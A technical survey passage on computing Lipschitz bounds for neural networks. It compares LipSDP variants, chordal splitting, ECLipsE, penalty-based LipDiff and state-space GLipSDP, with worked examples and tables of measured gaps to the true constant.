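In a feed-forward network, the nonzero blocks of the LipSDP matrix lie on or next to the diagonal. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use this pattern in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* to replace the large matrix inequality with several small ones. They call the resulting program Chordal-LipSDP.

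For two hidden layers and slopes between 0 and 1, the split introduces one unknown symmetric matrix $X_1$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T_1 \\ T_1 W_1 & -2T_1 + X_1 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -X_1 & W_2^\top T_2 \\ T_2 W_2 & -2T_2 + W_3^\top W_3 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The matrix $X_1$ plays the same role as the transition matrices between residual blocks. It cancels when we add the two matrices where they overlap, and the split keeps the optimal bound. A suitable choice is

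$$X_1 = 2T_1 - \tfrac{1}{\rho} \, T_1 W_1 W_1^\top T_1 ,$$

because the second matrix is then exactly what remains of the LipSDP matrix after eliminating its first block row.

Xue and colleagues derive this decomposition from a general theorem about sparse matrices. The theorem represents a matrix as a graph with one point for each row, where points i and j are connected if entry (i, j) may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has a connection between two points that are not neighbors in the cycle. A matrix with a chordal graph is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices, each confined to a group of rows that are all connected to each other. For LipSDP, each group consists of two consecutive layers. In the dense matrix of an unrolled residual network, all rows are connected to each other, so the theorem can't be used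 to split it into smaller matrices.

The largest networks tested have 2 inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons. The original matrix has 2,452 rows, while the small matrices have at most 100 each. Using the small matrices adds many unknowns. Each matrix $X_i$ between two layers of 50 neurons has 1,275 different entries, for a total of 61,200 across the network, compared with 2,450 neuron weights.

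Xue and colleagues solved both versions with MOSEK on a 28-core computer with 125 GB of memory. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP for networks with more than 20 layers. It was not necessarily faster for networks with 10 or fewer, because the overhead of creating the small constraints can outweigh the savings.

#### Which of the results are valid

Chordal-LipSDP has a parameter $\tau$ that controls how many neighboring neurons the multiplier $T$ may couple. With $\tau = 0$, $T$ is diagonal and the program has the same optimum as LipSDP-Neuron. Larger values add the couplings between neurons that made LipSDP-Network invalid. After publication, Xue and colleagues learned of the error and noted in a footnote that in general only $\tau = 0$ certifies the Lipschitz constant.

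The theorem about splitting is unaffected, because it concerns only where the nonzero entries are. The run times for $\tau = 0$ also remain meaningful. The paper presents $\tau$ as a way to get tighter bounds with little extra computation, and reports that raising it improved the estimates by at least a factor of ten, but those lower estimates are not Lipschitz bounds.

Even with a diagonal $T$, the method helps only with depth, not width, because each small matrix still covers two full layers. A network with a single hidden layer cannot be split at all. Wang and colleagues note that methods of this kind do not scale to practical networks for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs.

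### Passing one matrix from layer to layer

ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani, goes further and solves the small problems one after another instead of jointly. It divides the LipSDP inequality by $\rho$ and eliminates one block row at a time. If $T_i$ now stands for the multipliers after this division, the elimination gives the recursion

$$X_0 = I, \qquad X_i = 2T_i - T_i W_i X_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top T_i , \qquad i = 1, \dots, l-1 ,$$

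and after the last hidden layer the bound is

$$\rho = \lVert W_l X_{l-1}^{-1} W_l^\top \rVert_2 .$$

Any nonnegative diagonal matrices $T_i$ that keep every $X_i$ positive definite give a valid bound. The matrix $X_{i-1}$ contains all the information the method needs about the earlier layers, so it can discard their weights and multipliers, and its memory use does not grow with depth.

The question is how to choose $T_i$ before seeing the rest of the network. A larger $X_i$ is better, but increasing it in one direction can reduce it in another. ECLipsE looks ahead by one weight matrix and maximizes the number $c_i$ for which

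$$X_i \succeq c_i \, W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1} .$$

This is a semidefinite program whose matrix covers only layers $i-1$ and $i$. The value $1/c_i$ is a squared Lipschitz bound for the part of the network from the input to the pre-activations of layer $i+1$. ECLipsE minimizes this bound with the earlier multipliers fixed, then moves to the next layer. Xu and Sivaranjani later proved, for an extended version of the method, that each step has a solution and that the matrix it passes to the next step is positive definite.

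ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP for networks with one hidden layer, because there are no further layers to consider, but its bound can be looser for deeper networks.

#### A calculation by hand

Take the function $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and compute it with two hidden layers. The first layer is the same as before. The second has one neuron for the sum of the two activations and one for their difference, and the output uses only the difference:

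$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Since $g$ is never negative, the extra ReLU changes nothing and the Lipschitz constant is still 1. The weight-norm product is 2.

By symmetry, ECLipsE gives both neurons of the first layer the same weight $t$. The recursion then gives

$$X_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2t - t^2 & -t^2 \\ -t^2 & 2t - t^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 X_1^{-1} W_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \frac{1}{t(1-t)} & 0 \\ 0 & \frac{1}{t} \end{pmatrix} .$$

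The diagonal entries are squared Lipschitz bounds for the sum and the difference. ECLipsE minimizes the larger entry, which is the bound for the sum, by setting $t = 1/2$. The entries are then 4 and 2.

For the second layer, only the weight $u$ of the difference neuron matters, because the output does not depend on the other neuron. The corresponding entry of $X_2$ is $2u - 2u^2$, which reaches its maximum of $1/2$ at $u = 1/2$. The final bound is $\rho = 2$, or $L = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$.

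LipSDP optimizes all the multipliers together and finds the exact constant. It can move $t$ toward 1, which lowers the bound for the difference to 1 and lets the bound for the sum grow without limit. ECLipsE cannot do this because it fixes $t$ before taking $W_3$ into account.

#### Closed formulas

ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs altogether. It gives all neurons in a layer the same weight,

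$$T_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i} I \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sigma_i = \lVert W_i X_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \rVert_2 .$$

Each layer then requires only some matrix algebra and one spectral norm. The norm can be approximate, since any estimate above $\sigma_i / 2$ keeps $X_i$ positive definite. Only the norm in the final formula for $\rho$ must not be underestimated.

In the example, ECLipsE-Fast also has $t = 1/2$ in the first layer. In the second layer, $\sigma_2 = 4$, so both neurons get the weight $1/4$. The entry of $X_2$ for the difference is then $3/8$, and the bound is $\sqrt{8/3} \approx 1.633$.

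The formula also shows how much ECLipsE-Fast can gain. Substituting $T_i$ into the recursion gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i} I \preceq X_i \preceq \frac{2}{\sigma_i} I .$$

The left inequality implies $\sigma_{i+1} \le \sigma_i \lVert W_{i+1} \rVert_2^2$, so the bound is never larger than the weight-norm product. The right inequality implies that $\sigma_{i+1}$ is at least half of $\sigma_i \lVert W_{i+1} \rVert_2^2$. ECLipsE-Fast can therefore improve on the product by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per hidden layer, or 32 over ten hidden layers. For the ten-layer network of Scaman and Virmaux, the ECLipsE-Fast bound would still be at least 35 times the value from their grid search.

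Syed and Hu looked for other closed formulas for the multipliers that satisfy the LipSDP inequality. They show that the weight-norm product and ECLipsE-Fast are two special cases, and they derive a family of new bounds. A simple condition explains how such formulas work. If $T_i$ is diagonal and

$$T_i^{-1} \succeq W_i X_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top ,$$

then $X_i \succeq T_i$, so $X_i$ is positive definite. ECLipsE-Fast satisfies the condition with a multiple of the identity matrix. Another option comes from Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix by the sums of the absolute values in its rows. Placing these row sums on the diagonal of $T_i^{-1}$ satisfies the condition and gives each neuron its own weight. In the example, the second layer's row sums are 4 and 2, and the bound falls from 1.633 to 1.414, the same as for ECLipsE.

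*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, from September 2026, reviews these methods and reports that ECLipsE bounds are nearly as tight as those of LipSDP in practice, ECLipsE-Fast bounds are usually looser, and bounds from the variants of Syed and Hu often fall in between. None of these bounds is guaranteed to be close to the LipSDP optimum.

The paper also applies the recursion to a network that controls a physical system. A full stability test would need a matrix covering every neuron. Eliminating the earlier layers leaves matrix inequalities whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers and the size of the controlled system. To recover some of the lost tightness, the method alternates between improving the weighting of the inputs with the neuron weights fixed and improving the neuron weights with the input weighting fixed. A similar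 second pass could help in the example above, where ECLipsE fixes $t$ too early.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Wang and colleagues keep the full matrix but avoid the interior-point method. Their formulation, EP-LipSDP, replaces the matrix inequality with a penalty in the objective that applies whenever the matrix has a positive eigenvalue. EP stands for exact penalty, meaning the new problem has the same optimal value as the original.

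For one hidden layer and slopes between 0 and 1, a simplified version minimizes

$$J(\rho, T) = \rho + \kappa \, \max\big(0, \, \lambda_{\max}(M(\rho, T))\big) ,$$

where $M(\rho, T)$ is the LipSDP matrix, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue and $\kappa$ is a fixed number. The only remaining constraints are that $\rho$ and the entries of $T$ must not be negative, which are easy to enforce.

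Choosing $\kappa$ is difficult. If it is too small, the minimizer can violate the matrix inequality. For the single neuron $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the point $\rho = 0$, $t = 1$ gives a matrix with largest eigenvalue 0.618, so it violates the inequality. With $\kappa = 1/2$, the objective at this point is 0.309, below the squared Lipschitz constant of 1.

The solution uses a fact that LipSDP already implies. If $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W_1$, then neuron $j$ changes by at most $\lVert w_j \rVert_2 \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2$. Suppose that the largest eigenvalue is some $\mu > 0$. Then for any two inputs,

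$$\lVert W_2 \Delta v \rVert_2^2 \le \rho \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 + \mu \big( \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \Delta v \rVert_2^2 \big) \le \Big( \rho + \mu \big( 1 + \textstyle\sum_j \lVert w_j \rVert_2^2 \big) \Big) \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 .$$

With $\kappa = 1 + \sum_j \lVert w_j \rVert_2^2$, the factor on the right equals $J(\rho, T)$. So $\sqrt{J}$ is a valid Lipschitz bound at every point, even where the matrix inequality fails. For the single neuron, $\kappa = 2$, and the same point now gives $J = 1.236$ and a bound of 1.112.

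The minimum of $J$ also equals the LipSDP optimum. It is no higher, because the penalty is zero wherever the matrix inequality holds. It is no lower, because adding $\mu$ to each diagonal entry of $T$ gives a solution of the original inequality whose $\rho$ equals the value of $J$.

Wang and colleagues' version covers deeper networks, with a few additional unknowns and a slightly larger penalty factor. For these networks, the bound on each neuron also includes the squared norms of all earlier weight matrices, so the penalty factor grows quickly with depth. A small error in the largest eigenvalue can then have a large effect on the Lipschitz bound.

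#### How LipDiff minimizes the penalty form

The LipDiff implementation minimizes the objective using gradient steps, much as in neural network training. It uses the Adam optimizer and runs on graphics processors.

1. It starts from the multipliers that reproduce the weight-norm product, which are known in closed form.
2. It estimates the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm. This algorithm multiplies the large matrix by a vector 15 to 50 times and builds a small matrix with a similar largest eigenvalue.
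3. It computes the gradient of the objective and updates the unknowns.

The Lanczos algorithm needs only matrix-vector products, so LipDiff can skip the zero blocks. Each gradient step takes little computation, but reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for an interior-point method. But users can stop early and still have a bound at least as good as the weight-norm product.

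The table shows results for the score of a single class. Wang and colleagues ran MOSEK on the server's processors and LipDiff on its graphics processors, each with 80 GB of memory, so the times reflect differences in hardware as well as in the algorithms.

| Network | Matrix rows | Weight-norm product | LipSDP with MOSEK | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.90 (29 s) |
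| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 512 | 1,809 | 17.29 | 7.43 (649 s) | 7.76 (238 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | Out of memory | 14.76 (179 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | Out of memory | 14.82 (2,777 s) |

LipDiff came within 5% of the LipSDP optimum on the two networks for which MOSEK could solve the program. On the larger networks, its results depended heavily on the starting point. Starting from random multipliers, LipDiff gave bounds of 2,202 on the convolutional MNIST network and 1,732 on the CIFAR-10 network, both far worse than the weight-norm product.

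General-purpose first-order solvers did not perform well. SCS took almost four hours on the network with two hidden layers and returned 7.38, just below MOSEK's 7.43. Such a solver may stop at a point that slightly violates the matrix inequality, so Wang and colleagues could not say whether 7.38 was a valid bound. Another, COSMO, failed to converge on a matrix with about 800 rows.

#### AlexNet

Wang and colleagues also applied LipDiff to parts of AlexNet. For the last three fully connected layers, with a matrix of 17,409 rows, the bound fell from 67.77 to 22.41. For the last three convolutional layers, with 140,609 rows, it fell from 2,886.73 to 2,354.77. They used the ordinary weight norms for the first two convolutional layers. Multiplying the bounds for all these layers gives a bound 73% below the weight-norm product.

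The bound for the convolutional layers is not a strict certificate. Wang and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue exactly for their other final bounds, but the matrix for the convolutional layers was too large, so they used a Lanczos estimate with 9,200 steps. Such estimates approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so the bound may be slightly too small.

The improvement is also modest relative to how large these bounds can be. Reducing Scaman and Virmaux's weight-norm product for AlexNet by 73% would still leave a bound of about $10^7$.

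### Describing convolutions without unrolling them

LipDiff and ECLipsE treat a convolution as a large weight matrix. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* instead describes it the way control engineers describe a filter, which processes a signal one position at a time and stores the earlier values it still needs in a vector called the state.

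A small example is the moving average $y_i = \tfrac{1}{2} u_i + \tfrac{1}{2} u_{i-1}$. Its state is the previous input, $s_i = u_{i-1}$. For a signal with 1,000 positions, the unrolled matrix has 1,000 columns, but the following identity at a single position is enough to bound the Lipschitz constant:

$$u_i^2 - y_i^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} (u_i - s_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \big( s_{i+1}^2 - s_i^2 \big) .$$

When we add this up over all positions, the state terms cancel, because the value that leaves one position enters the next and the state is zero before the signal starts and after it ends. The squares on the right are nonnegative, so $\sum y_i^2 \le \sum u_i^2$ and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for signals of any length.

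A semidefinite program can search for such identities. If $F$ is the matrix that turns $(s_i, u_i)$ into $(s_{i+1}, y_i)$, the condition for a convolutional layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix} P & 0 \\ 0 & X_{\text{in}} \end{pmatrix} - F^\top \begin{pmatrix} P & 0 \\ 0 & X_{\text{out}} \end{pmatrix} F \succeq 0 .$$

The matrices $X_{\text{in}}$ and $X_{\text{out}}$ weight the changes in the channels before and after the layer, and $P$ weights the state. In the example, $X_{\text{in}} = X_{\text{out}} = 1$ and $P = 1/2$.

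Images need two states, one that moves along the rows and one that moves down the columns. For a layer with a 3 × 3 kernel (the grid of positions that it combines) and 32 input and 32 output channels, the two states have 128 entries in total. The condition for the convolution and its activation function has 192 rows for an image of any size, whereas the unrolled condition has 12,544 rows for a 14 × 14 image.

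The program, called GLipSDP, uses one such condition per layer and links them through the matrices $X_i$. It has the same optimum as LipSDP for fully connected networks, but it is looser for images because the condition for two states is sufficient but not necessary, and because all positions in the image must share the same weights. The proof assumes that the convolution keeps every output beyond the edge of the image, but real networks usually discard these outputs.

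#### Results on convolutional and residual networks

In tests on an ordinary notebook computer with convolutional networks trained on MNIST, LipSDP ran out of memory on every network except the smallest, which had two layers and 8 channels. On that network it gave a tighter bound than GLipSDP but took more than 5,000 times as long. Like GLipSDP, an earlier program from 2023 called CLipSDP describes convolutions by their states, but it puts all layers into one matrix. It gave the same bounds as GLipSDP but fell further behind in speed as the networks got deeper.

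In the next table, LipSDP uses unrolled convolutions and splits the networks into pieces to save memory. For the residual networks, it bounds each branch and adds 1 for the skip connection.

| MNIST network | Norm product | Split LipSDP | GLipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 423.7 | 292.4 (17 s) | 201.5 (126 s) |
| 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | 16.06 | 9.629 (7,344 s) | 7.042 (909 s) |
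| 18-layer residual, fully connected | 443,500 | 127,800 (1 s) | 7,265 (59 s) |
| 18-layer residual, convolutional | $7.8 \times 10^8$ | $9.8 \times 10^7$ (77,471 s) | $3.6 \times 10^8$ (98 s) |

Analyzing the blocks jointly gave a tighter bound for the fully connected residual network. Applying GLipSDP to each block separately and multiplying the results gave about 59,000, eight times the joint bound.

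For the convolutional residual network, split LipSDP instead gave a bound almost four times tighter than GLipSDP's, even though it ignored the sign of the branches and any interaction between blocks. GLipSDP's looser description of convolutions must have weakened its bound more than both of these simplifications weakened split LipSDP's. However, GLipSDP was nearly 800 times faster, finishing in under two minutes instead of more than 21 hours.

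GLipSDP can also run out of memory. It failed on a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers and on a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. One likely reason is that the first fully connected layer receives every pixel of every channel, so its condition is large again. Splitting the networks into pieces worked for both. The first network's bound was 556,400, compared with a norm product of about 16 million. The improvement was smaller for the CIFAR-10 network, from 16.9 million to 12.1 million, and the computation took almost two and a half hours.

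### How the methods compare

The choice of method depends on whether a network is deep, wide or convolutional. The table compares the methods for activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1. The running times come from different computers and networks, so they show only what is feasible.

| Method | Bound compared with LipSDP | Largest matrix in one step | Large cases and times |
|---|---|---|---|
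| LipSDP with MOSEK, unsplit | Same | All inputs and neurons | 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons: 12 minutes |
| Chordal-LipSDP, diagonal $T$ | Same | Two consecutive layers | 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons: faster than LipSDP |
| EP-LipSDP (LipDiff) | Same at the optimum, looser if stopped early | All inputs and neurons, but only in products with vectors | CIFAR-10 network with 22,529 matrix rows: 46 minutes |
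| ECLipsE | Same for one hidden layer, otherwise may be looser | Two consecutive layers | Time grows in proportion to depth |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Usually looser | One layer, with no semidefinite program | Time hardly grows with depth |
| GLipSDP | Same for fully connected layers, looser for images | One layer, independent of image size for convolutions | 18-layer convolutional residual network: 98 seconds |

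## How far the bounds exceed the true constant

A solver that finds the exact LipSDP optimum still returns a number that may lie well above the true Lipschitz constant. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the constant and its bounds always come in the same order:

$$\text{true constant} \le \text{pattern bound} \le \text{LipSDP-Neuron} \le \text{LipSDP-Layer} \le \text{weight-norm product} .$$

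The pattern bound, which many papers call the formal global Lipschitz constant (FGL), is the largest norm of the Jacobian over all slope matrices. The LipSDP bound is never smaller than this, because for every slope matrix $D$ the changes $\Delta v = D \Delta z$ satisfy all the neuron constraints. A certificate therefore has to cover these changes even if no input produces them.

The table gives all five values for four small networks. The last one has three neurons and appears again below.

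| Function | True constant | Pattern bound | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer | Weight-norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Three neurons at 120° | 1 | 1 | 1.061 | 1.061 | 2.121 |

The two losses on the right appeared in earlier examples. One arises because LipSDP-Layer must use the same weight for every neuron in a layer, and the other because the weight-norm product uses only the fact that activations never increase distances. The two losses on the left affect even the best version of the program.

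### Slope patterns that no input produces

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its Jacobian is $d_1 + d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the slopes of the two neurons. One neuron is on for positive $x$ and the other for negative $x$, so the slopes always add up to 1, even for chords that cross zero. Between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, for example, both slopes are 1/2. The pattern bound is 2 because it allows both slopes to be 1 at once.

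LipSDP also gives 2, with $T = 2I$ and $\rho = 4$. If the input changes by $\delta$ and the two activations by $p$ and $q$, the quadratic form of the LipSDP matrix is

$$-(2\delta - p + q)^2 - 2(p + q)^2 ,$$

which is never positive.

The ratio between the pattern bound and the true constant has no upper limit. Changing the bias in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ from $-1$ to 0 gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is zero everywhere. The weights don't change, so the pattern bound and the LipSDP bound are still 1.

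But the pattern bound is exact for many networks with one hidden layer. If the rows of $W_1$ are linearly independent, then $W_1 x + b_1$ can take any value, so every pattern of on and off neurons occurs for some input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a first layer with at most 784 neurons will usually meet this condition. The input that produces the worst pattern may have pixel values that no real image has, but a global bound covers those inputs too. The example above fails the condition because $W_1 = (1, -1)^\top$ has two rows and only one column.

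In deeper networks, the pattern bound can exceed the true constant even when the rows are independent. The second hidden layer of a ReLU network receives only nonnegative numbers, so a neuron there with negative weights and a negative bias never turns on. The pattern bound still includes patterns in which that neuron has slope 1.

### What the 2019 comparison shows

Fazlyab and colleagues based their claim that the bounds are nearly exact on $\lVert W_l \cdots W_1 \rVert_2$, which they call the naive lower bound. This is the norm of the Jacobian when all neurons are on, and it can exceed the true constant.

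The lower bound is valid if at least one input turns every neuron on. A linear program can test this because, when all neurons are on, every pre-activation is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so requiring them all to be positive gives a set of linear inequalities. The claim about the MNIST networks, which have five hidden layers, depends on the result of this test.

LipSDP's bound was only slightly looser than the pattern bound on those networks, so any large error would have to come from activation patterns that no input produces.

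The naive lower bound is exact for networks with no negative weights, provided that each neuron has at least one positive weight. In such a network, switching a neuron off cannot increase any entry of the Jacobian, so the norm is largest when all neurons are on, and large positive inputs turn them all on. The random network in the published LipSDP code is an example, since all its weights lie between 0 and 1/2, but trained networks have weights of both signs.

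### What LipSDP loses compared with the pattern bound

The three-neuron network in the table isolates the loss between the pattern bound and LipSDP. It has two inputs and computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1^\top x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2^\top x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_3^\top x) ,$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are vectors of length 1 that point in directions 120° apart. The three vectors add up to zero, and any two of them add up to minus the third. Whichever neurons are on, the gradient has length 0 or 1, so both the true constant and the pattern bound are 1. LipSDP gives $\rho = 9/8$ with $T = \tfrac{3}{2} I$, or $L \approx 1.061$.

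To see that no other multiplier does better, evaluate the quadratic form at these three combinations of changes and add up the results:

| $\Delta x$ | $\Delta v$ |
|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | the first coordinates of $a_1, a_2, a_3$ |
| $(0, 2)$ | the second coordinates of $a_1, a_2, a_3$ |
| $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ |

For each neuron, the terms $\Delta v_i (\Delta z_i - \Delta v_i)$ sum to $\lVert a_i \rVert_2^2 - 1 = 0$, so the multipliers have no effect. The output changes are 0, 0 and 3, and the total is $9 - 8\rho$. The matrix inequality requires this total to be at most zero, so $\rho$ must be at least 9/8.

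The last combination is impossible because the activations change while the input does not, and it violates every neuron constraint. But the other two combinations have a surplus that exactly offsets this violation, and a matrix inequality depends only on the total.

#### A guarantee for one hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the loss has a fixed limit. Let $a_i$ be row $i$ of $W_1$, written as a column and multiplied by the neuron's output weight. The gradient is then $\sum_i d_i a_i$. Writing each slope as $d_i = (1 + s_i)/2$ with $s_i = \pm 1$, the square of the pattern bound is

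$$\max_{s_i = \pm 1} \; \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i,j} (a_i^\top a_j)(1 + s_i)(1 + s_j) .$$

The LipSDP optimum has the same form, except that unit vectors $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_n$ in a space of high dimension take the place of the number 1 and the signs:

$$\rho = \max_{\lVert u_i \rVert_2 = 1} \; \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i,j} (a_i^\top a_j)\,(u_0 + u_i)^\top (u_0 + u_j) .$$

Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line. In the three-neuron network, the best choice is to place $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ at 120° to each other, which is impossible with signs.

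A theorem by Nesterov says that replacing signs with unit vectors can increase the maximum of a quadratic form like this by at most a factor of $\pi/2$. The proof turns the vectors back into signs. It cuts the space with a random plane through the origin, then assigns $+1$ to the vectors on one side and $-1$ to those on the other. If two unit vectors have inner product $c$, the product of their signs is on average $\tfrac{2}{\pi} \arcsin c$. For a positive semidefinite quadratic form, the average result is at least $2/\pi$ times the vector optimum, and some plane must do at least as well as the average. Taking square roots gives

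$$\text{LipSDP-Neuron} \le \sqrt{\pi/2} \cdot \text{pattern bound} \approx 1.253 \cdot \text{pattern bound} .$$

If the rows of $W_1$ are also linearly independent, the same factor applies to the true constant, so dividing a LipSDP bound by that factor gives a lower bound. Wang and colleagues computed a LipSDP bound of 4.82 for one class score of an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. (They describe the layer as having 128 neurons, but the parameter count they report fits 256.) Assuming independent rows, the true constant for that score is between 3.85 and 4.82, and the weight-norm product of 9.31 is between 1.9 and 2.4 times the true constant.

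The guarantee extends to MaxMin networks with one hidden layer and one output if the program uses the complete sorting constraint, because each pair of neurons then contributes a single slope between 0 and 1. It does not extend to deeper networks, because the slopes of different layers multiply each other and the squared norm is no longer a quadratic function of the signs.

Wang and colleagues write that an earlier paper, *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* by Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), connected Lipschitz estimation with matrix norms of this type. They say it also suggested that semidefinite programming is probably the best polynomial-time method for the problem, given standard conjectures in complexity theory. Pauli and colleagues state without qualification that SDP-based bounds are the best that can be computed in polynomial time.

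This can only be true of guarantees that cover all networks, because some individual networks have a tighter program than LipSDP. Any three signs satisfy $s_1 s_2 + s_1 s_3 + s_2 s_3 \ge -1$. Adding the corresponding inequality for the vectors $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ lowers the bound for the three-neuron network from 1.061 to the exact value of 1, and the program is still a small semidefinite program.

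### Bounds for changes in the largest coordinate

Many attacks on image classifiers limit the change to each pixel rather than the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The relevant measure is then the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. For a network with one output, the goal is the smallest $L$ with

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L \, \lVert x - y \rVert_\infty .$$

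Multiplying a Euclidean Lipschitz bound by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, gives a bound for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because $\lVert x - y \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\lVert x - y \rVert_\infty$. For MNIST the factor is $\sqrt{784} = 28$. The converted bound can be very loose. For example, a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and ignores the other 783 pixels has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in both norms, but converting its Euclidean constant gives 28.

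Wang, Prakriya and Jha instead built a program for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which Pauli and colleagues later adapted to sorting activations. It maximizes $W_2 \Delta v$ subject to the neuron constraints and $(\Delta x_j)^2 \le 1$ for every input coordinate. Each of these new conditions receives its own weight $\mu_j \ge 0$. For one hidden layer and slopes between 0 and 1, the resulting matrix inequality is

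$$\begin{pmatrix} \sum_j \mu_j - 2\rho & 0 & W_2 \\ 0 & -\mathrm{diag}(\mu) & W_1^\top T \\ W_2^\top & T W_1 & -2T \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

In this program, $\rho$ is the bound itself rather than its square. Multiplying the matrix from both sides by $(1, \Delta x, \Delta v)$ gives

$$2\rho \ge 2 W_2 \Delta v + \sum_j \mu_j \big(1 - (\Delta x_j)^2\big) + 2 \, \Delta v^\top T (W_1 \Delta x - \Delta v) .$$

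The last two terms are nonnegative when no coordinate changes by more than 1, so $\rho \ge W_2 \Delta v$. The result for larger changes follows by scaling. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, setting $T = 1$, $\mu_1 = 1$ and all other $\mu_j = 0$ certifies the exact value $\rho = 1$.

This program also has a guarantee for one hidden layer. The pattern bound is now the maximum of $\sum_{i,j} w_i d_i W_{ij} x_j$ over slopes $d_i$ between 0 and 1 and signs $x_j = \pm 1$, where $W_{ij}$ are the entries of $W_1$ and $w_i$ those of $W_2$. Each term contains one slope and one input sign. The program again replaces signs with unit vectors, and for sums of this kind Grothendieck's inequality limits the resulting increase to a constant factor below 1.783. This guarantee is weaker than the factor of 1.253 for the Euclidean norm because Nesterov's theorem requires a positive semidefinite quadratic form, which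 this sum is not.

### Measured gaps in MaxMin networks

Pauli and colleagues provide the most extensive comparison between upper and lower bounds. They trained MaxMin networks on MNIST to more than 96% accuracy, using adversarial examples with perturbations of bounded Euclidean norm. They obtained a lower bound by computing the norm of the Jacobian at 200,000 random inputs. They count weight matrices as layers, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. In the table, LipSDP-NSR is their program with constraints designed for sorting, and LipSDP-RR is the program applied to MaxMin rewritten with ReLUs.

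| Network | Sampled lower bound | LipSDP-NSR | LipSDP-RR | Weight-norm product | LipSDP-NSR / sampled | Product / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 5 layers, 32 units | 106.35 | 224.53 | 388.0 | 298.41 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 layers, 32 units | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 18 layers, 32 units | 267.32 | 17,432 | No result | 73,405 | 65 | 275 |

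The ratio of the LipSDP bound to the sampled value rises steeply with depth. LipSDP's advantage over the weight-norm product grows much more slowly, from 4% for two layers to a factor of 4.2 for 18. If the sampled value for the 18-layer network were close to the true constant, a robustness radius based on LipSDP-NSR would be about 65 times too small.

#### How much of the gap is due to sampling

The true constant lies between the sampled value and the best upper bound, so these ratios give the largest possible error. For the smallest networks, Pauli and colleagues also computed the pattern bound by trying every combination of sorted and unsorted pairs. One hidden layer of 16 units has 8 pairs and $2^8 = 256$ combinations, which took 5 seconds. A layer of 32 units has 65,536 combinations, which took 82 seconds. At that rate, 64 units would take about two months.

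These networks have far fewer hidden units than inputs, so the pattern bound should equal the true constant. The gap can then be split into its two parts.

| Hidden units | Sampled lower bound | Pattern bound | LipSDP-NSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.98 | 22.02 | 22.59 |
| 32 | 34.64 | 37.75 | 38.55 |

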